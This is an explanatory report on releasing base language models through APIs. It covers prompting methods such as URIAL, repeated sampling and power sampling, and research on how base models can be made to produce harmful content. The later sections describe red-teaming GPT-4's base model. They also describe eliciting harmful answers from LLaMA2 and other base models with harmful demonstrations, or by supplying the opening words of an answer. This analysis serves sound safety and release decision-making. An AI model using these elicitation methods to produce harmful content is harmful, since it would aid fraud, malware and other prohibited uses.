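# Offering a base model through an API: what users can obtain by prompting alone, and what the developer has thereby released

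## What a base model is and what an API for it gives users

A large language model is a program that takes some text and computes how likely each possible next piece is. Developers make one in two stages. In pretraining, the developer trains the model to predict an enormous quantity of text. The result is a base model, also called a pretrained model, which continues whatever text it receives. In post-training, the developer trains that model further so that it follows instructions, holds a conversation, reasons at length or refuses certain requests. The chatbots most people know have gone through both stages.

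Some companies have nonetheless offered base models to customers through an application programming interface (API). The model runs on the provider's computers, and the customer's software sends it text and gets text back. The customer has no access to the weights, the billions of numbers set by training that determine what the model does, but chooses every word of the input, which gives a lot of control over a base model. Anyone deciding on or judging such a release therefore has to ask how the developer can control misuse of a model that nobody has trained to refuse. They also have to ask whether the developer has released only the behaviour it saw and documented before launch, or everything that a patient customer with a modest budget can get by rewriting the prompt.

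### From predicting text to answering questions

Pretraining starts by cutting text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the training procedure penalises it by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token. If the text is "The capital of France is Paris" and the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.9, the penalty is about 0.1. If it had given 0.01, the penalty would be about 4.6. The procedure then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats these steps many times. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

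This procedure rewards the model for accurately predicting what people have written, not for being helpful or careful. That writing includes textbooks, forum arguments, tax advice, propaganda and working code. The model learns facts and skills because they improve its predictions. In post-training, the developer trains this model on examples of the desired responses (supervised fine-tuning) and afterwards rewards outputs that people prefer, or that a program can verify as correct (reinforcement learning).

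A base model continues the kind of document its prompt seems to come from. If a user sends "What is the capital of France?", a chat model answers that it is Paris. A base model may continue with questions about the capitals of Spain and Italy, as in a geography quiz, or with an answer and another poster's reply, as on a forum page. Sometimes it will simply answer, since the web is full of questions followed by answers. If the user sends "The capital of France is" instead, "Paris" becomes by far the most likely continuation. The base model's weights, and whatever they encode about France, are the same for both prompts.

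The term "base model" also has a looser meaning, and documents that matter for release decisions mix the two. Bengio and colleagues first use the term as above, for the pretrained model that post-training refines. They later define "model release" as making the base model accessible to others, either as downloadable weights or by API alone. Taken literally, that would exclude most commercial releases, because companies mostly sell post-trained models. The phrase there seems to mean the model underneath a product, whatever its training, as opposed to the product with its chat window and tools. OpenAI uses the looser sense too. Its *Deprecations*, a list of models due for retirement, gives GPT-5.4 mini as the "replacement base model" for several old fine-tuned models, though GPT-5.4 mini is not a raw text predictor. Only the narrow sense indicates whether a model has had any refusal training,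 so a statement that a company "offers its base model by API" needs checking before anyone draws conclusions from it.

### What a call to the model contains

Providers usually offer a base model through a completions endpoint, an API address that accepts any text and returns a continuation. Thinking Machines, a company that sells access to models for training and sampling, shows a typical call in its documentation, *OpenAI API Compatible Inference (in beta)*. The call names the model, supplies the unfinished sentence about France as the prompt, limits the continuation to 50 tokens, and sets the temperature to 0.7 and "top-p" to 0.9.

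Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. The model gives every token a score z, and the service picks a token with probability proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the temperature. If two candidate tokens have probabilities of 80 and 20 per cent at temperature 1, the odds between them are 4 to 1. At temperature 0.5 the odds rise to 16 to 1, so the service picks the likelier token 94 per cent of the time. At temperature 2 the odds fall to 2 to 1. Top-p excludes the least likely tokens. At a top-p of 0.9, the service draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 90 per cent.

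A base model also does not reliably stop on its own. One contributor to OpenAI's developer forum, answering the question *How to request the older models davinci-002 and babbage-002?*, warned that these models will keep writing because OpenAI never trained them to emit the token that ends an output. This is why the API has a length limit and stop sequences, which are strings that cut off the continuation as soon as they appear. For example, someone who wants one quiz answer can make the line break a stop sequence, so the output ends before the rest of the quiz.

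Customers can also request many continuations of the same prompt, which makes rare outputs easier to obtain. A continuation that turns up on average once in a hundred samples has a 63 per cent chance of appearing at least once in a hundred draws. OpenAI's product page for *davinci-002*, one of the company's last base models, listed a price of 2 dollars per million tokens. At that price, a hundred continuations of 500 tokens each cost about ten cents, plus the charge for the prompt. The lowest paid tier was limited to 10,000 tokens a minute, so the batch took perhaps five minutes.

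Some services return probabilities along with the text. According to OpenAI's *Completions*, the reference page for its endpoint, a call can return the probabilities of alternative tokens at each position. Thinking Machines' *API Reference* describes an option that returns log-probabilities for the prompt itself. A customer can use it to compare the probabilities the model assigns to two sentences without sampling any text.

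A chat endpoint takes a list of messages instead of free text. The server puts them into a template, with markers that separate the developer's standing instructions, the user's turns and the assistant's turns, and passes the resulting string to the model. A chat model is therefore also continuing text. Fireworks, a company that hosts open models, has a setting that shows customers the exact string their messages became. A completions endpoint applies no template, so the customer writes the whole string. Fireworks' *Create Completion* also accepts a list of token numbers as the prompt, which lets the customer choose each token.

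The type of endpoint does not determine the type of model it serves. The example model on that same Fireworks page is an instruction-trained version of Kimi K2, and OpenAI for years served an instruction-trained model, GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, through its completions endpoint. A completions endpoint can also have safeguards. OpenAI's reference page lists three reasons a continuation may end: the model reached a stopping point, it hit the length limit, or a content filter removed something. The filter is separate from the model, so it works even if the model has not been trained to refuse requests.

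The API does not give customers the model's weights, so they cannot retrain the model themselves, inspect its internals or keep running it after the provider switches it off. Providers sometimes sell retraining as a separate service, as OpenAI did for davinci-002, so many customers of base models have had more than prompt access. Withholding the weights also does not prevent distillation, which Bengio and colleagues describe as training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", because the student can learn from text obtained through an API.

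### Why OpenAI put GPT-3 behind an API

OpenAI had faced the choice between releasing weights and offering an API once before, with GPT-2. OpenAI (2024) told a US government agency that in 2019 it worried the model might be useful for things like phishing emails, released it in stages, saw no significant misuse and then published the full weights. GPT-3 was much more capable. On 11 June 2020 OpenAI (2020) announced that it would offer models from the GPT-3 family through an API, in a private beta, with a general "text in, text out" interface. The model was meant to match the pattern of its prompt, and customers could "program" it by showing it a few examples. OpenAI thus advertised adaptation by prompting as the use of the product from the start, so it is hard to argue that behaviour customers obtain by clever prompting lies outside what the company was offering.

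OpenAI gave three reasons for offering the models through an API instead of open-sourcing them. First, selling access would help pay for its research, safety and policy work. Second, the models were so large that hardly anyone except bigger companies could run them, and an API would let small businesses use them too. Third, an API made it easier to respond to misuse. Since nobody could predict all the uses, OpenAI felt it was "inherently safer" to start with narrow access and broaden it over time than to publish a model and be unable to adjust access if harmful applications appeared.

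The first reason is financial and affects safety only through what the money is spent on. The second has lost some of its force. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has more than twice GPT-3's 175 billion parameters, and Hugging Face, the main public repository of model weights, provides a short command that lets users serve the base version from their own completions endpoint. The hardware is still expensive, but customers can rent it. The third reason is the one that still matters for a release decision, but it holds only if the developer notices the misuse and the API is the only way to access the model. OpenAI could take both conditions for granted in 2020.

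OpenAI also reviewed each customer's application before it went live, looking hardest at how open-ended it was. Applications that let people generate large amounts of text from arbitrary prompts were, in its view, "especially susceptible to misuse", and it preferred designs with a person in the loop, filters on the output or limits on length and topic. A bare completions endpoint open to anyone with a credit card is about as open-ended as an application can be. The 2020 launch is therefore a stronger precedent for offering a base model through an API with such a review than for offering one without it. Experience since then gives the misuse argument some support, since OpenAI says API access let it disrupt state-linked hackers, though the models they were abusing, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, were post-trained.

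### Who offers base models in 2026

OpenAI began to move away from offering base models through its API in the middle of 2023. Its *GPT-4 API general availability* reported that the chat endpoint, then a few months old, already carried 97 per cent of the company's API traffic for GPT models. It labelled the completions endpoint "legacy" and said that OpenAI had no plans to release new models publicly on it. OpenAI said that the chat format gave better results and some protection against prompt injection, in which text from an outsider overrides a developer's instructions. A chat format can keep the two separate. In January 2024, babbage-002 and davinci-002 replaced the original GPT-3 base models. OpenAI gave access to the base version of GPT-4 only to researchers it selected.

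On 26 September 2025 OpenAI announced that it would shut down babbage-002 and davinci-002 on 28 September 2026. It cited declining usage and did not mention safety. On 22 April 2026 it announced that versions customers had fine-tuned would shut down on 23 October 2026. It recommended small GPT-5 models as replacements, so customers who wanted a base model got no successor. By November 2026 OpenAI's list of upcoming shutdowns no longer included either model, which is consistent with retirement on schedule.

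The remaining providers are companies that host other developers' open-weight models, and their selection also shrank during 2026. In April, Thinking Machines' *Model Lineup* listed seven base models, including DeepSeek-V3.1-Base and Llama 3.1 70B. The company retired all seven on 12 June. In November, its *Models & Pricing* listed two, both from Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family. The larger has 35 billion parameters, of which it uses 3 billion for each token, and costs $0.54 per million prompt tokens and about $1.34 per million output tokens. Thinking Machines recommends base models for research on post-training and for customers who plan to do all the post-training themselves, but it also sells access to customers who only want to prompt them.

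*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (Marks and Vollberg, October 2026) illustrates what such a customer gets. Marks and Vollberg asked ten models to rate how good or bad it would feel to win or lose small sums of money. Nine were post-trained. They added the base version of Llama 3.1 405B to test whether a pattern they had seen, stronger ratings for gains than for equal losses, came from post-training. The base model showed it too, which they treat as preliminary evidence that the pattern does not come from post-training alone. They reached the model on 3 February through OpenRouter, a gateway that passes requests to many hosts. They adapted it with a prompt, a short script with labelled speakers that broke off mid-sentence where a number belonged, and limited the reply to 20 tokens. Of 4,800 rating trials, 4,626 gave a usable number, though in 191 of those the model had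 only repeated the sum of money in the question.

When Marks and Vollberg returned in June to collect their main data, the provider had withdrawn the model, so they could not run it again. They also note that OpenRouter may send requests for the same model name to different hosts, or to versions compressed in different ways, and that it offers no fixed snapshots. A developer or auditor who tests a base model through such a gateway cannot be certain that next month's customers will get the same model.

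The effect of withdrawing a base model from an API depends on whether its weights are public. OpenAI never published the weights of davinci-002, so once it closes the endpoint, nobody outside the company can prompt the model. OpenAI promised in 2020 that API access would be adjustable in this way. Llama 3.1 405B disappeared from one gateway, but anyone with enough hardware can still download it and serve it through an endpoint without review, filtering or monitoring of prompts.

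## How prompts alone make a base model useful

The unfinished script that Marks and Vollberg sent to Llama 3.1 405B worked because a language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of every possible text. The probability of a continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the prompt and the tokens before it. A call to a completions endpoint draws one sample from the distribution p(continuation | prompt). Each prompt has its own distribution, so customers choose which one to sample from when they choose the prompt.

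### Prompts as evidence about the document

After "Marie Curie was", a list of nationalities goes on with "Polish" and a careers leaflet with "a physicist", so the model has to guess from the earlier text which kind of document it is continuing. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, argued that in-context learning, a model's adaptation to a task from the text in its prompt, is a by-product of this guessing. Their formula, written here as a sum where they use an integral, is:

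p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)

The sum is over "concepts", the paper's term for hidden properties that the sentences of a document share. Each concept leads to its own prediction, and the prompt determines how much weight that prediction gets.

The names in this example come from Xie and colleagues, but the numbers are invented. Suppose a sentence like "X was ..." has a probability of 0.8 of coming from a text about occupations and 0.2 of coming from a text about nationalities. Nationality words are ten times as likely in the nationality text. "Polish" follows "Marie Curie was" with probability 0.02 in the occupation text and 0.6 in the nationality text. With no examples, the probability of "Polish" is 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.6, or about 14 per cent. If the user first writes "Albert Einstein was German", the odds in favour of nationalities rise from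 1:4 to 10:4. A second line, "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", raises them to 25:1, and the probability of "Polish" rises to about 58 per cent.

Xie and colleagues proved a version of this for documents generated by a mixture of hidden Markov models, which are simple random processes that move between unseen states and emit a token at each step. As the number of examples grows, the error falls to the lowest level possible. A prompt full of examples is odd text, since real biographies do not jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". The proof therefore requires each example to carry more information about the right concept than is lost in the unnatural jump between examples, and longer examples carry more. The theorem also assumes that the concept was in the pretraining mixture. If real models work this way, a prompt can only select a task already learned in pretraining, so pretraining fixes what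 customers can reach before anyone decides about access.

The supporting experiments used a small synthetic dataset. Models trained on it learned from examples in the prompt, and the hidden concepts in the data were crucial to this ability. Accuracy depended on the order of the examples, and in some settings models did better with no examples than with a few, as also happens with real models. Larger models did better than smaller ones with the same pretraining loss, which the theory does not explain.

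Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Latent Variable Models*, doubted that results for hidden Markov models carry over to natural language. They dropped the hidden Markov assumption and treated the prompt as evidence about a hidden variable that covers both the task and its format. One of their example prompts has a film review marked "Positive", another marked "Negative" and a third with no label. In their analysis, the model classifies the third review optimally only if the prompt leaves no doubt about the task, so the best demonstrations are those that indicate the task most strongly. Wang and colleagues searched for such demonstrations with a language model of under a billion parameters and reused them on models of up to 175 billion. This raised average accuracy across eight GPT models and eight classification datasets significantly above the baselines. An API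 customer could likewise search on a small model locally and send only the finished prompt to the large one.

The Bayesian reading has critics. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites work from the same year which found that language models violate the martingale property. Under this property, a Bayesian learner's predictions do not shift, on average, when it takes in more data drawn from those same predictions. Language models are therefore probably at best roughly Bayesian. This still supports the practical lesson that a prompt works by making one kind of document much more likely than its rivals, but it does not justify treating the theorem as a guarantee about what prompts cannot elicit.

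### Framing, demonstrations and a preamble

The simplest method is to write the start of a document that would naturally continue with the text the user wants. Someone who wants a summary can paste in an article and add a line reading "Summary:". *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) lists four unhelpful things base models do without such framing: they repeat the question, add more questions, supply background, or answer in a way people do not like. Lin and colleagues got answers fairly consistently with a Markdown-style template that marked where the question ended and the answer began. The answers were mediocre, with GPT-4 rating those from Llama-2-7b 3.05 for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 5.

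Demonstrations, which are worked examples whose pattern the model continues, did better. A few plain question-and-answer pairs raised the score to 3.32. Lin and colleagues then built a store of 800,000 pairs and retrieved the most similar ones for each new question, which raised the score to 3.98. They got a higher score, 4.22, with three fixed examples in a more careful style, placed after a preamble of instructions. They called this method URIAL, for "Untuned LLMs with Restyled In-context Alignment".

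URIAL's three sample answers imitate ChatGPT's style. Each opens by engaging with the question, lists points where that suits, and closes with a friendly summary. One question is about renewable energy, another asks for role-play as a detective, and the third asks for help in hurting a friend who stole money. The answer to the third comforts the user, explains the ethical problem and suggests something better. The preamble, adapted from the one for Llama-2-chat, describes a helpful, polite and honest assistant that may decline to answer. The whole prompt takes 1,011 tokens, which would add about a fifth of a cent to each question at the old price of davinci-002.

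Lin and colleagues chose this approach after measuring how much post-training changes a model's choice of tokens. They had Llama-2-7b-chat answer 1,000 requests, always taking its most likely token. At each position, they gave the base model the same preceding text and checked how highly it ranked the chat model's token. The base model ranked it first at 77.7 per cent of positions and among its top three at 92.2 per cent. Two other pairs of models gave similar results. The tokens that differed most were often stylistic, such as "Hello", "However" and "Remember", or belonged to apologies and refusals. Differences were largest near the start of an answer. Lin and colleagues concluded that the knowledge in the answers comes mainly from pretraining, and that post-training mostly teaches an assistant's style.

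The measurement supports the claim about knowledge better than the claim that post-training is superficial. At every position, the base model was continuing text that the chat model had already steered. A few tokens can also determine the rest of an answer. In an answer of 200 tokens, 8 per cent is 16 tokens, and one of those may be the "sorry" that turns the answer into a refusal. This gives someone releasing a base model more reason for concern, because a user who supplies the first few words of an answer has already got past the part where the two models differ most.

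URIAL scored well on Lin and colleagues' own test, which used 800 ordinary requests and 200 malicious ones. With URIAL, the base version of Mistral-7B averaged 4.63 over six qualities, compared with 4.44 for Mistral's instruction-trained version. The base version of Llama-2-70b averaged 4.74, above its chat version's 4.67 and close to GPT-4's 4.8. The weaker Llama-2-7b averaged 4.33, below its chat version's 4.47. Performance on coding and mathematics was poor compared with OpenAI's models, and Lin and colleagues say such tasks may still need post-training.

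Llama-2-7b scored 1.57 on safety with the bare template, 4.29 with URIAL and 4.97 with a longer version of URIAL containing eight examples. So a prompt can make a base model refuse malicious requests about as reliably as a chat model does. But the customer writes the prompt, and can leave out the refusals or include examples of complying with such requests.

### How close this comes to post-training

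*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) tested URIAL on more models and with a more established benchmark, MT-Bench, which had supplied only 8 per cent of the requests in Lin and colleagues' test. In MT-Bench, a model answers a question and then a follow-up, and GPT-4 marks each answer out of 10. The models tested included the base version of GPT-4, which Zhao and colleagues accessed through OpenAI's programme for researchers.

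| Model | First answer: base with URIAL | First answer: post-trained | Follow-up: base with URIAL | Follow-up: post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.95 | 8.27 | 5.31 | 7.73 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 8.28 | 8.78 | 7.14 | 8.25 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

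The prompted base model won on the first answer in only two cases, both with models that Lin and colleagues had already tested. It always lost on follow-up questions, often badly. Zhao and colleagues suspected that the demonstrations were the cause, because they all stopped after one answer. When they extended the three URIAL examples with a second question and answer, Llama-3.1-8B's follow-up score rose from 5.31 to 6.44, so part of the deficit came from using single-answer examples.

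Tests of URIAL's separate parts showed that the preamble of rules made almost no difference to the scores, while the sampling settings made a large difference. At temperature zero, with a penalty on repetition, the base version of Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.61 with no examples, against 7.00 with URIAL. The examples also improved scores, and sample answers without their questions worked nearly as well as complete pairs. But pairing answers with the wrong questions lowered scores severely. In one test with six examples, it reduced Llama-3.1-8B's score from 7.81 to 2.13. This fits the conditioning account, since a document in which answers ignore the questions is likely to continue that way.

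Adding more examples to the prompt stopped raising scores on the first answer after 10 to 30 examples. Choosing examples carefully helped more than adding them. Zhao and colleagues tried 100 candidates as a fourth example, kept the best, and repeated the search for a fifth and a sixth. This raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 6.95 to 7.81, closing about two thirds of the gap to its post-trained version. However, they chose the examples by their scores on the same benchmark, which inflates the result, and the gains on a second benchmark were less consistent.

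Zhao and colleagues also compared prompting with training on the same examples. For Llama-3.1-8B, training needed at least 2,000 examples to match the first-answer score that prompting reached with 20 to 30. Withholding fine-tuning from API customers is therefore unlikely to prevent them from making the model follow instructions, though it hampers them more in longer conversations, where training was clearly better.

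The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Both found that a short prompt turns a base model into a usable assistant for single questions, and Zhao and colleagues showed that the prompted model falls short of a good commercial chat model. The models are from 2023 and 2024, so the scores are out of date. Both benchmarks also reward an assistant's manner as well as the content of its answers, and someone who wants one correct procedure or one working program may not care about manner.

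### Sampling many times and choosing

A user can also ask again. If one sample succeeds with probability p and the samples are independent, all n fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 2 per cent and n = 100, this comes to 87 per cent. Reaching 95 per cent takes 149 samples. The samples have to vary, so the method needs a temperature above zero.

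The formula holds for one task with one success rate, and putting a benchmark average into it gives answers that are far too high. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) reports results for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small base model from Alibaba, on 120 problems from AIME, an American school mathematics competition. The model solved 10 per cent of the problems with one attempt at each and 30 per cent with 16. If every problem had a success rate of 10 per cent, 16 attempts would have solved 81 per cent. The model solves some problems often and others almost never, and more attempts help little with the second group. To predict the result of a hundred attempts, an evaluator has to estimate the success rate of each task separately.

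Even so, sampling a base model repeatedly can get much more out of it. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with versions of the same models after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, the kind of training behind current reasoning models. The study measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k samples is correct. The mathematics tests covered Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The base models received no demonstrations, only the prompt used in the reinforcement training or the benchmark's default prompt, and many of their outputs were badly formatted or made no sense.

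The reinforcement-trained models were clearly better with one sample per problem, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark with tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 per cent at 128 samples. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training makes correct solutions more frequent but adds no new ones, and that the model loses some it had before. In one training run, single-sample accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 samples, fell. Training on a stronger model's outputs did extend the range of problems a model could solve.

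A wrong argument can end in the right number, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems that the models had solved. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the base model had answered 25 of these correctly, and it had produced at least one sound argument for 24 of them. On AIME it did so for 5 of 6, leaving aside one unclear case. They also point out that random typing would eventually produce a correct proof, so the result is meaningful only because 128 or 1,024 samples is a practical number to draw. Their experiments on code and images started from models that already had some post-training, so only the mathematics results are about base models in the strict sense.

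In 2026, researchers have disputed what the curves mean more than the curves themselves. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during reinforcement learning, though a growing number of other problems stopped being solved, and the paper concludes that the training does add new ability. Whether the ability is new depends on the definition, because a problem that the base model solves once in a thousand tries on average has a 77 per cent chance of showing no success in 256. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) attributes the crossing curves to training moving probability from some problems to others, not to a fixed ceiling set by the base model. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) proves that the curves cross if and only if the losses from training extend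 into a closely spaced range of the hardest problems. This result would also explain why longer training kept the trained model ahead in earlier work.

Neither side of this argument denies that a base model can solve many more problems in hundreds of attempts than in one, so a developer can make a release decision before the argument is settled. A base model that does worse than the company's chat model when tested once per question may still be the more capable of the two for a customer who samples a few hundred answers to each question. The models in these experiments were small, so it is uncertain how far this extends to the largest models.

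### Better answers without an answer key

Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of the k sampled answers is correct. In the mathematics experiments, a program identified the correct answers using an answer key, which real users don't have. Yue and colleagues say they did not intend pass@k to measure practical usefulness. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried to get a single good answer out of a base model using only the model's own probabilities.

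One method samples whole answers in proportion to p^α, the probability of the answer raised to a power, with α = 4, so that likely answers become much more likely. This differs from lowering the temperature to 1/4, which sharpens each token's distribution separately, without regard to what comes later. Suppose an answer can begin in two ways. The first beginning has only one possible ending, and that answer has a probability of 0.4. The second has two possible endings, each giving an answer with a probability of 0.3. Sampling at temperature 1/4 weights the beginnings by 0.4^4 and 0.6^4, so it selects the second 84 per cent of the time, although neither of the resulting answers is the most likely one. Sampling from p^4 weights them by 0.4^4 and 0.3^4 + 0.3^4, so it selects the first 61 per cent of the time. In a long calculation, the second beginning is like a plausible opening that leads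 to many continuations that are each unlikely.

Nobody can compute p^α for all possible answers, so Karan and Du approximate it with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard statistical method. Their program generates a block of 192 tokens, goes back to a random earlier point and rewrites everything from there. It then compares the probabilities of the old and new versions, and keeps the new one with a probability that depends on their ratio. After ten attempts, it moves on to the next block. For answers of average length on their mathematics test, this takes about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. At davinci-002's old price, that is roughly a cent per answer, plus the charge for sending the earlier text back with every call.

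Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 49.6 per cent of the problems in MATH500, a set of competition problems, with ordinary sampling. Karan and Du's method, power sampling, raised that to 74.8 per cent, and reinforcement learning on similar problems raised it to 78.5. On HumanEval, a set of programming tasks outside the reinforcement training, power sampling scored 57.3 per cent and reinforcement learning 53.7. Low temperature alone reached 69.0 per cent on MATH500, more than three quarters of the improvement from power sampling. Zhao and colleagues had likewise found that the sampling settings produced much of the improvement credited to URIAL. Karan and Du's largest gain, 51.9 points on HumanEval, came from Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, which they list among their base models although it has had instruction training.

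Later work has made power sampling faster and raised doubts about how widely it works. *Power-SMC* (2026) samples from the same distribution 7 to 40 times faster, and matched or beat the original method in 13 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reduces computation by rewriting only around the points where the model is most uncertain about the next token. On AIME, however, *What RL Brings to Reasoning* found next to no benefit. With the same settings, Qwen3-4B-Base solved 13.75 per cent of the 2025 problems using power sampling, against 13.33 per cent when it always took the most likely token, and on 90 older problems power sampling did slightly worse. The share of answers that never reached a conclusion rose from 12.2 to 22.4 per cent. Power sampling relies on likely answers being right more often than unlikely ones, which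 may not hold for problems near the limit of the model's ability.

The original algorithm also needs each version's token probabilities, which not every API returns. A provider can block the algorithm by withholding them, but users could still set the temperature and sample repeatedly.

### Wording, drift and the work of choosing

How much the wording of a prompt matters depends on what changes. Wang and colleagues describe in-context learning as sensitive to the choice, format and order of the demonstrations, though they report that order did not matter for the ones their method had selected. Lin and colleagues replaced all three URIAL examples with others of similar quality, and the average score went from 4.63 to 4.64. Zhao and colleagues, by contrast, caused a collapse by mismatching questions and answers. These two results suggest that a base model tolerates many different prompts as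 long as each is coherent. If a tester tries one clumsy prompt and gets nonsense, the prompt may be the cause, so the result doesn't show that the model lacks an ability.

Informal reports about GPT-4's base model suggest that this matters more as models improve. The fullest account comes from one independent researcher's messages, which readers cannot check because the researcher had no permission at the time to publish any outputs. The researcher found the model far stronger on technical subjects than the base model of the GPT-3.5 generation, but much more sensitive to flaws in the prompt. Older models would continue an inconsistent prompt and work the flaws into the story. With GPT-4's base model, small defects often made the continuation go wrong, and sometimes the output contained a complaint about the gibberish so far and then ended. The researcher also found it hard to push the text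 in a direction that the prompt made unlikely. One commentator's interpretation was that a better predictor infers more from every detail of the prompt, including details the writer did not intend, which is what one would expect from the conditioning account.

The same researcher reported that when a prompt contained a couple of paragraphs of careful writing, the continuation reflected a good deal about the writer, but that shorter prompts led to stereotypes. So a prompt written by an expert, in an expert's vocabulary, will probably get a more expert continuation than a beginner's request for the same information. Nobody has published a controlled test of this on GPT-4's base model.

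Long outputs tend to drift because each sampled token becomes part of the text that the model continues, so one odd sentence makes further odd sentences more likely. The researcher countered this by generating four continuations of 100 tokens at a time, picking one by hand, often cutting it off midway, and continuing from there. The four nearly always included something worth keeping. When the researcher chose less strictly, the model's imitation of the researcher's own style drifted into other voices. The finished text depends on the person's choices as well as the model, so its quality is weak evidence of what the model would write unattended.

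Choosing among the outputs also takes most of the effort. A hundred 500-token continuations are cheap to buy, but they contain some 33,000 words and take more than two hours to read. When code has automatic tests, a computer does the checking and the user can sample thousands of times. For an essay or advice, somebody has to read the candidates, and a reader who does not know the subject may pick a fluent wrong answer. A second model can take over some of this work. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, GPT-based judgments of which answer was better agreed with human judgments 87.8 per cent of the time. Those judgments were about general quality, however, and a model that picks the better-written of two answers may miss a technical error that makes it useless.

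## What harmful uses researchers have obtained by prompting

Base models are awkward to use, and some people have taken the awkwardness for a safeguard. A model that meets a question with more questions, the reasoning goes, is no more help to a fraudster than to anyone else, so only post-trained models are worth misusing. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Misuse Potential of Base Large Language Models via In-Context Learning*, called this a prevalent assumption and set out to refute it. (They are a different team from the Wang and colleagues who treated prompts as evidence about a hidden task.)

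People who say that a model "can be misused" may mean any of three things: that it complies with harmful requests, that its answers are accurate and detailed enough to act on, or that it provides uplift, which is how much better people perform a task with the model than with the other tools they have. A model can comply but write nonsense, or write a good answer that anybody could have found with a search engine. Researchers can establish compliance by reading the output. To establish quality, they need someone who knows the subject or a test of what the output does. To establish uplift, they have to compare people who have the model with people who don't.

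### What happened when experts tried GPT-4's base model

The best-known evidence for the assumption is a footnote in OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety document for the 2023 model. OpenAI had recruited more than 50 outside experts in fields such as chemistry, cybersecurity and disinformation to act as red teamers, meaning they deliberately tried to make the model behave dangerously. The document compares the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI launched with an early version trained to follow instructions but with few safety measures. According to the footnote, OpenAI left out the base model because it "proved challenging for domain expert red teamers to use effectively".

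OpenAI picked these testers for their research or industry experience in a risk area, which does not imply skill at writing prompts for a text predictor. The document does not describe which prompts they tried or what help they had. The footnote is decent evidence that a chemist who types questions into a base model will be disappointed, but weak evidence about a chemist with a good prompt. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, the URIAL prompt brought GPT-4's base model within a point of the post-trained version on first answers, so a prompt like it would probably have removed much of the testers' difficulty.

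The difficulty of working out a prompt also doesn't last, because once one person has done it, thousands can copy the result. OpenAI could skip testing the base model because it gave access only to researchers it selected. A developer that sells access to a base model can't cite the footnote as a reason to skip the testing.

There is some evidence that base models need little help to follow instructions. In *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, An, Kim and Kim (2024) trained base models on responses alone, without the corresponding instructions. The models still answered a wide range of instructions, as did base models that were given responses in the prompt instead of training. This agrees with Zhao and colleagues' result for sample answers without questions. These findings suggest that base models learn how answers relate to requests in pretraining, so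 the prompt only has to indicate that an answer comes next.

### Five base models and 240 harmful questions

Wang and colleagues tested five base models with open weights: LLaMA2 in its 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter sizes, and 7-billion-parameter models from two Chinese developers, Baichuan and InternLM. They assembled 240 questions, 30 in each of eight categories that OpenAI prohibits: illegal activity, hate speech, malware, fraud, physical harm, pornography, privacy violations and economic harm. They gave each model the questions with no demonstrations, with URIAL, with three plain question-and-answer pairs, and with three harmful demonstrations they had prepared. For comparison, they also fine-tuned each model's chat version on a small harmful dataset, a known way to undo refusal training.

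GPT-4 then rated every answer from 1 to 5 on relevance (how well it obeys the malicious instruction), clarity, factual accuracy, depth (how far it supports its statements with evidence) and technical detail. The paper calls the average of these five scores the risk level. For LLaMA2-7B, it was 3.05 without demonstrations and 4.30 with harmful ones, compared with 3.93 for the maliciously fine-tuned chat version. The prompted base model also scored higher than the fine-tuned chat model on the other four. Wang and colleagues concluded that almost anyone could get a base model to produce content as harmful as what malicious fine-tuning produces.

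The results for LLaMA2-70B show what is wrong with the average:

| LLaMA2-70B | Obeys | Clarity | Accuracy | Depth | Detail | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, no demonstrations | 3.55 | 4.01 | 3.86 | 2.21 | 2.02 | 3.13 |
| Base, URIAL | 1.22 | 4.99 | 4.99 | 3.77 | 1.49 | 3.29 |
| Base, three plain pairs | 4.72 | 4.30 | 4.47 | 2.50 | 2.55 | 3.71 |
| Base, harmful demonstrations | 4.22 | 4.97 | 4.85 | 3.65 | 3.30 | 4.20 |
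| Chat version, maliciously fine-tuned | 3.14 | 4.86 | 4.79 | 3.44 | 2.28 | 3.70 |

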